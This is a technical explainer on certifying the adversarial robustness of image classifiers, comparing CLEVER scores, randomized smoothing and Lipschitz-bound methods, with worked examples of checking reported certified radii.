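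CLEVER is most useful while a network is still being designed. A developer comparing two architectures wants to measure the robustness of the unmodified networks, often in the ℓ∞ norm. Smoothing changes both networks and can change which one is better. CLEVER needs no retraining and does not depend on the success of any particular attack. The comparison is fair only if both networks are scored on the same images and target classes with the same N_b, N_s and R. Even then, the samples can miss rare points where the gradient is steep, so the less robust network can get the higher score.

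An attack should come first because it takes far fewer passes through the model. Projected gradient descent repeatedly steps in a direction that increases the model's loss and projects the result back into the allowed ball. The version in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* takes 40 steps, with one gradient each, while the smallest setting in the 2018 CLEVER sweep takes 51,200 gradients. If the attack and CLEVER rank two models differently, neither ranking can be relied on.

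### The classifier and the norm

A smoothing certificate applies to the majority vote over many noisy copies of an input, so it does not cover a system that must classify with a single forward pass. The remaining options for such a system are a CLEVER score or a deterministic bound on the base classifier.

The ℓ∞ guarantee that Gaussian smoothing implies is usually too small to be useful on large images, and CLEVER gives only an estimate. An ℓ∞ certificate needs a proven bound on the network's Lipschitz constant in that norm. *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (Han and Kim, 2025) describes several methods that compute such bounds layer by layer. The bounds are loose mainly because of unstable ReLUs, whose input can be positive or negative within the ball, so the methods have to allow for both cases.

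Han and Kim tighten the bound by replacing the most influential unstable ReLUs with linear functions and then fine-tuning the network. The bound therefore applies only to the modified network. Their largest network had 17 million parameters, and they tested on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 2 brightness steps out of 255. They also list CLEVER among work on "tighter upper bounds" for the local constant. This could mislead readers because CLEVER's estimate can be below the true constant.

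### Access, training and passes

Smoothing has its clearest advantage when the model is available only through queries. Someone who can send images to a remote service and read the labels can add the noise, count the labels and compute a certificate without access to the weights or gradients. If the service accepts only 8-bit images, the user has to round and clip each noisy image before sending it. The certificate still holds, because these steps come after the noise is added and so count as part of the base classifier. But it covers only the user's vote over many noisy copies of an image, so each protected answer takes many queries.

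If the model can't be trained on noise and no denoiser suits the data, smoothing will mostly produce abstentions or certificates for wrong answers. Noise training also makes the base classifier less steep. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* estimated the local Lipschitz constant of a ResNet-110 as 235 without noise, 27 after training at σ = 0.12 and 3.8 after training at σ = 1.0. CLEVER scores may therefore also improve, provided the margin shrinks proportionally less than the Lipschitz constant.

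CLEVER is a poor choice for a budget of a few hundred passes. An attack can use those passes to look for a counterexample, and smoothing can certify a radius of up to 1.5σ with 100 noisy copies.

### Proven bounds for an existing network

Dividing the margin by a proven upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant gives a certificate with no error probability, but it is hard to get a bound small enough to be useful. For the ResNet-110 trained without noise, multiplying the layers' constants gives a bound of 23 billion, about a hundred million times the estimate of 235. The true local constant lies between the two.

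Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, compute much tighter ℓ2 bounds for feedforward networks. An older method, LipSDP, describes the whole network in one large optimisation problem, which quickly becomes too slow as layers are added. Xu and Sivaranjani split that problem into small ones and solve them in order, so the work grows in proportion to the number of layers. At each layer, the algorithm does the following:

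1. It bounds how far the input to each unit can move when the network's input moves within the ball.
2. It adds this movement to the unit's value at the centre of the ball, which gives a range.
3. It finds the smallest and largest slopes of the activation function over that range.
4. It uses these slopes to solve the layer's problem and passes a matrix that summarises the result to the next layer.

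If a ReLU's input is 3 at the centre and can move by at most 2, it stays between 1 and 5, where the ReLU has a slope of exactly 1, so the algorithm can treat it as linear. If the input can move by 4, it ranges from −1 to 7, and the algorithm has to allow any slope from 0 to 1. Smaller balls therefore give tighter bounds. Xu and Sivaranjani found that in very small balls the bound came close to the exact constant at the centre.

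The method has three variants, all of which give valid upper bounds. The fastest uses a closed formula at each layer, the most accurate solves a larger problem, and the third falls between them in speed and accuracy. Because numerical solvers sometimes fail, the program checks each solution and uses a simpler variant when a check fails.

To use the method for a classifier, one can subtract the rival class's row of the last weight matrix from the predicted class's row. The network's only output is then the margin between the two classes, and the bound can replace CLEVER's fitted end point. It is valid to try several values of R and keep the largest certified radius, because the bound is deterministic and has no error probability. In smoothing, doing this would raise the error probability.

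Scale is the main limit. The tests used randomly generated networks and networks trained on MNIST, so they do not show that the method works on an ImageNet classifier. The smaller random networks had 5 inputs, 2 outputs and 5 to 25 layers of 10 to 60 units.

### Networks built with a known constant

The alternative is to design the network so that its Lipschitz constant is known from the start. In LipNeXt, every weight matrix is orthogonal, so it preserves distances. The network mixes neighbouring parts of the image by shifting some channels by one position, which only rearranges numbers. Its activation function takes the absolute value of some channels. None of these steps can increase the ℓ2 distance between two inputs, so the network has a constant of at most 1, and a single forward pass gives both the prediction and the certificate.

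Hu and colleagues trained versions with up to 2 billion parameters. The table compares their ImageNet results with those of LiResNet, an earlier network of the same kind, and with the smoothing results at σ = 0.5 reported earlier.

| Method | Accuracy without perturbation | Certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| LiResNet, 51 million parameters | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt, 1 billion parameters | 40.2% | 21.1% |
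| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Smoothed ResNet-50, 2019 | 57% | 37% |
| Smoothing with a diffusion denoiser | 74.4% | 52.4% |

LipNeXt improves on its predecessor, but a smoothed ResNet-50 from 2019 certifies far more images at this radius. Enlarging LipNeXt from 1 to 2 billion parameters added only 1.3 points.

The gap is much smaller on CIFAR-10. With extra training images from a diffusion model, the best LipNeXt was 92.7 percent accurate and certified 55.8 percent of images at a radius of 0.42. Smoothing with a denoiser at σ = 0.25 was 86.6 percent accurate and certified 57.0 percent at the slightly larger radius of 0.5.

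As with σ in smoothing, users have to choose a target radius in advance. Hu and colleagues trained a separate ImageNet model for a radius of 0.14, which certified 41.2 percent of images. Users cannot convert an existing network, because the constraint has to hold throughout training. The approach also excludes standard attention layers. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

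A claimed Lipschitz constant is easier to test than a CLEVER score. A single gradient norm above the constant, at any point in the region, disproves it, so CLEVER's sampling step can test someone else's bound. For LipNeXt, a checker can also compute the largest singular value of each weight matrix, which should be 1. This check is useful because training lets the matrices drift slightly by using an approximation, and corrects them only once per epoch. A checker also needs to know whether the constant applies to the difference between two class scores or to the whole vector of scores, since the second requires the factor of √2.

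### Smoothing against a Lipschitz certificate

In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) ran smoothing and a Lipschitz certificate on the same network. Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, so each pixel has its own margin and radius. To change the predicted classes of several pixels at once, an attacker needs a perturbation at least as long as the square root of the sum of their squared radii. If every pixel has a radius of 0.06, a perturbation of 0.1 can change the classes of at most two. Certified pixel accuracy is the share of pixels guaranteed to remain correct under the worst perturbation of a given size.

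Massena and colleagues tested a network with a built-in Lipschitz constant on 128-by-128 photographs of pets. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.1 and α = 0.01, smoothing needed more than 1,000 samples to certify more pixels than the Lipschitz bound did. With that many samples, it took about 2,000 times as long per image. They tuned σ separately for each sample size, so a badly chosen σ does not explain the result. But the network was designed for Lipschitz certificates. On an ordinary network, the product of the layer constants would certify almost nothing, and smoothing would easily certify more.

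They also compared two networks on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, using images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and α = 0.001. They applied smoothing to an unconstrained network trained with noise. The table gives certified pixel accuracy, with abstentions counted as errors.

| ℓ2 radius | Lipschitz network, 1 pass | Smoothing, 60 passes | Smoothing with more passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 81.8% | 53.5% | 83.1% (80 passes) |
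| 0.17 | 77.3% | 38.9% | 84.8% (120 passes) |

The sharp rise with a few more passes occurs because the number of passes limits the radius that can be certified. The error probability of 0.001 is shared across more than a million pixels. After correcting for this, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of at most 0.55σ with 60 passes and 1.0σ with 120. Certifying a radius of 0.17 with 60 passes therefore requires a σ of at least 0.31. The best 60-pass run used σ = 0.4, and the noise hid too much of the image. With 120 passes, σ could be lowered to 0.2.

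The Lipschitz network took about 0.1 seconds per image and smoothing took 60 to 63 seconds, roughly 600 times as long. Doubling the passes from 60 to 120 added only about 3 seconds, so most of the smoothing time probably went to the statistical tests for each pixel. Faster tests could narrow the gap considerably.

A certificate can be fast to compute but weak. Massena and colleagues also trained a Lipschitz network to find polyps in images from inside the bowel. The network takes about 0.05 seconds per image, fast enough to assist a surgeon. But at a radius of 0.1, the certificate guarantees only that the network misses at most 61 percent of polyp pixels. They acknowledge that Lipschitz networks do not match smoothed networks that can use many samples or a diffusion model.

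### Adding a Lipschitz constant to a smoothing certificate

In the worst case behind the smoothing theorem, the base classifier's output drops from 1 to 0 at a flat boundary. If the classifier has a known Lipschitz constant L, its output must instead fall over a distance of at least 1/L. The smoothed probability then changes more slowly, and *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* uses this to certify a larger radius.

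In the paper's example, with L = 4, σ = 0.12 and a leading-class probability of 0.9, the ramp raises the standard radius from 0.154 to about 0.18. The gain almost disappears when σ is much larger than the width of the ramp or when the vote is nearly unanimous. The method needs the base classifier's class probabilities, because a plain vote jumps from one class to another and has no Lipschitz constant. The Clopper–Pearson bound therefore doesn't apply, and the paper uses a confidence bound for averages instead.

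The extra radius is only as reliable as the estimate of L. The paper estimates L by searching for steep points with gradient ascent, which can miss the steepest one. It also evaluates the resulting constant only at the input, although the constant should hold throughout a ball around the input. Both shortcuts can make the radius too large. If the true L in the example were 8, the radius would be about 0.16, so a claim of 0.18 would be false. The paper therefore presents its results as an approximation that helps explain why attacks often fail beyond the certified radius.

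If the constant is estimated, the stated confidence no longer applies to the extra distance, but it still applies to the standard radius. A careful report would therefore give both numbers, 0.154 as certified and 0.18 as estimated.

The certified radius remains guaranteed if the Lipschitz constant used to compute it is proven rather than estimated. For a LiResNet trained with noise, the estimated local constant was 4.8 and the product of the layer constants was 6. Using a proven value of 6 in the example gives a certified radius of about 0.165. For the ResNet-110, the product is so large that using it would not noticeably improve the radius.

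### Checking a CLEVER score

A reported CLEVER score needs at least these checks:

1. Ask for N_b, N_s and R, along with the norm and the rival class. Multiply N_b by N_s to get the number of gradients, and ask whether the batches reused points.
2. Repeat the run with several other random seeds. If the scores for one model vary by as much as the difference between two models, the scores cannot rank them.
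3. Double N_b and N_s, first separately and then together, and compare the scores image by image.
4. Treat a score equal to R, or gradient norms close to zero, as a warning of gradient masking or too small a sample. Also compute the gradient at the input itself, since its norm should not exceed the fitted end point.
5. Run a strong attack limited to the claimed radius. For a targeted score, the attack should aim at the same rival class.

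The attack usually takes far fewer passes than a repeated run, so it makes sense to try the attack first. If it succeeds, one forward pass on the perturbed input confirms the result. If it fails, the score is still only an estimate. When gradient masking is likely, the attack should not rely on the network's own gradients.

Suppose a supplier reports an ℓ2 radius of 0.65 for an image, based on 5 batches of 10 points with R = 5. The margin is 2.4, so the fitted end point must have been about 3.7. The run used 50 gradients, about a thousandth of the number used in the smallest setting of the 2018 sweep.

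Three repeats with new seeds give radii of 0.62, 0.20 and 0.69. The fitted end point varies this much because the fit uses only five maxima. The gradient at the image has a norm of 5.2, so the Lipschitz estimate of 3.7 is too low. With a margin of 2.4, the margin-over-Lipschitz rule cannot support a radius above 2.4/5.2, or 0.46.

An attack then finds a perturbation of length 0.31 that makes the network predict the rival class, so the claimed radius is false. The margin fell by at least 2.4 over that distance, so the true constant is at least 7.7, about twice the supplier's estimate. The average of the four scores, 0.54, is also too large. The attack doesn't confirm the score of 0.20, which could be too large as well. The checker can report only that the true radius is at most 0.31.

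### Checking a smoothing radius

A smoothing radius is easier to check because part of the check is simple arithmetic:

1. Ask for n, α and σ, and make sure that n is the size of the second sample and not n₀. The radius cannot exceed σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)), which is `sigma * norm.ppf(alpha ** (1 / n))` in Python with SciPy.
2. Ask for the vote count and recompute the Clopper–Pearson bound and the radius from it.
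3. Draw new noise and take a larger vote. A certified radius r requires p_A to be at least Φ(r/σ). If an upper confidence bound from the new vote is below that value, the original certificate was wrong, even if nobody has found a perturbation that changes the answer.
4. Confirm that the deployed system takes the vote with the same network, the same σ and the same pixel units.

A radius that uses both p_A and p_B needs one more check, because each class has its own confidence bound and the bounds must all hold at once. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* points out that some earlier work gave each bound an error probability of α/2, which is too high when the votes also decide which class is the runner-up. Dividing α by the number of classes is safe, but with a thousand classes it loosens the bounds more than necessary. The paper uses a first sample to merge unlikely classes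 into one group, so that α is usually divided among only three to five groups. The ceiling in step 1 still applies, because dividing α can only lower it.

Suppose a report gives a certified radius of 0.78, with n = 50, α = 0.001 and σ = 0.5. Even if all 50 votes are for the same class, the lower bound on p_A is 0.001^(1/50), or 0.871, and the radius is 1.13σ, or 0.57. The reported radius is 1.56σ, which is impossible with these settings for any network and image, so a reader can reject it without attacking the network or running it again.

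The reported radius of 0.78 is wrong because it was calculated from the leading class's observed share of the votes, 47 out of 50 or 0.94, instead of the Clopper–Pearson lower bound. That bound is 0.764, which gives a radius of 0.36. Certifying 0.78 at the same σ and α would take at least 113 votes, all for the same class.
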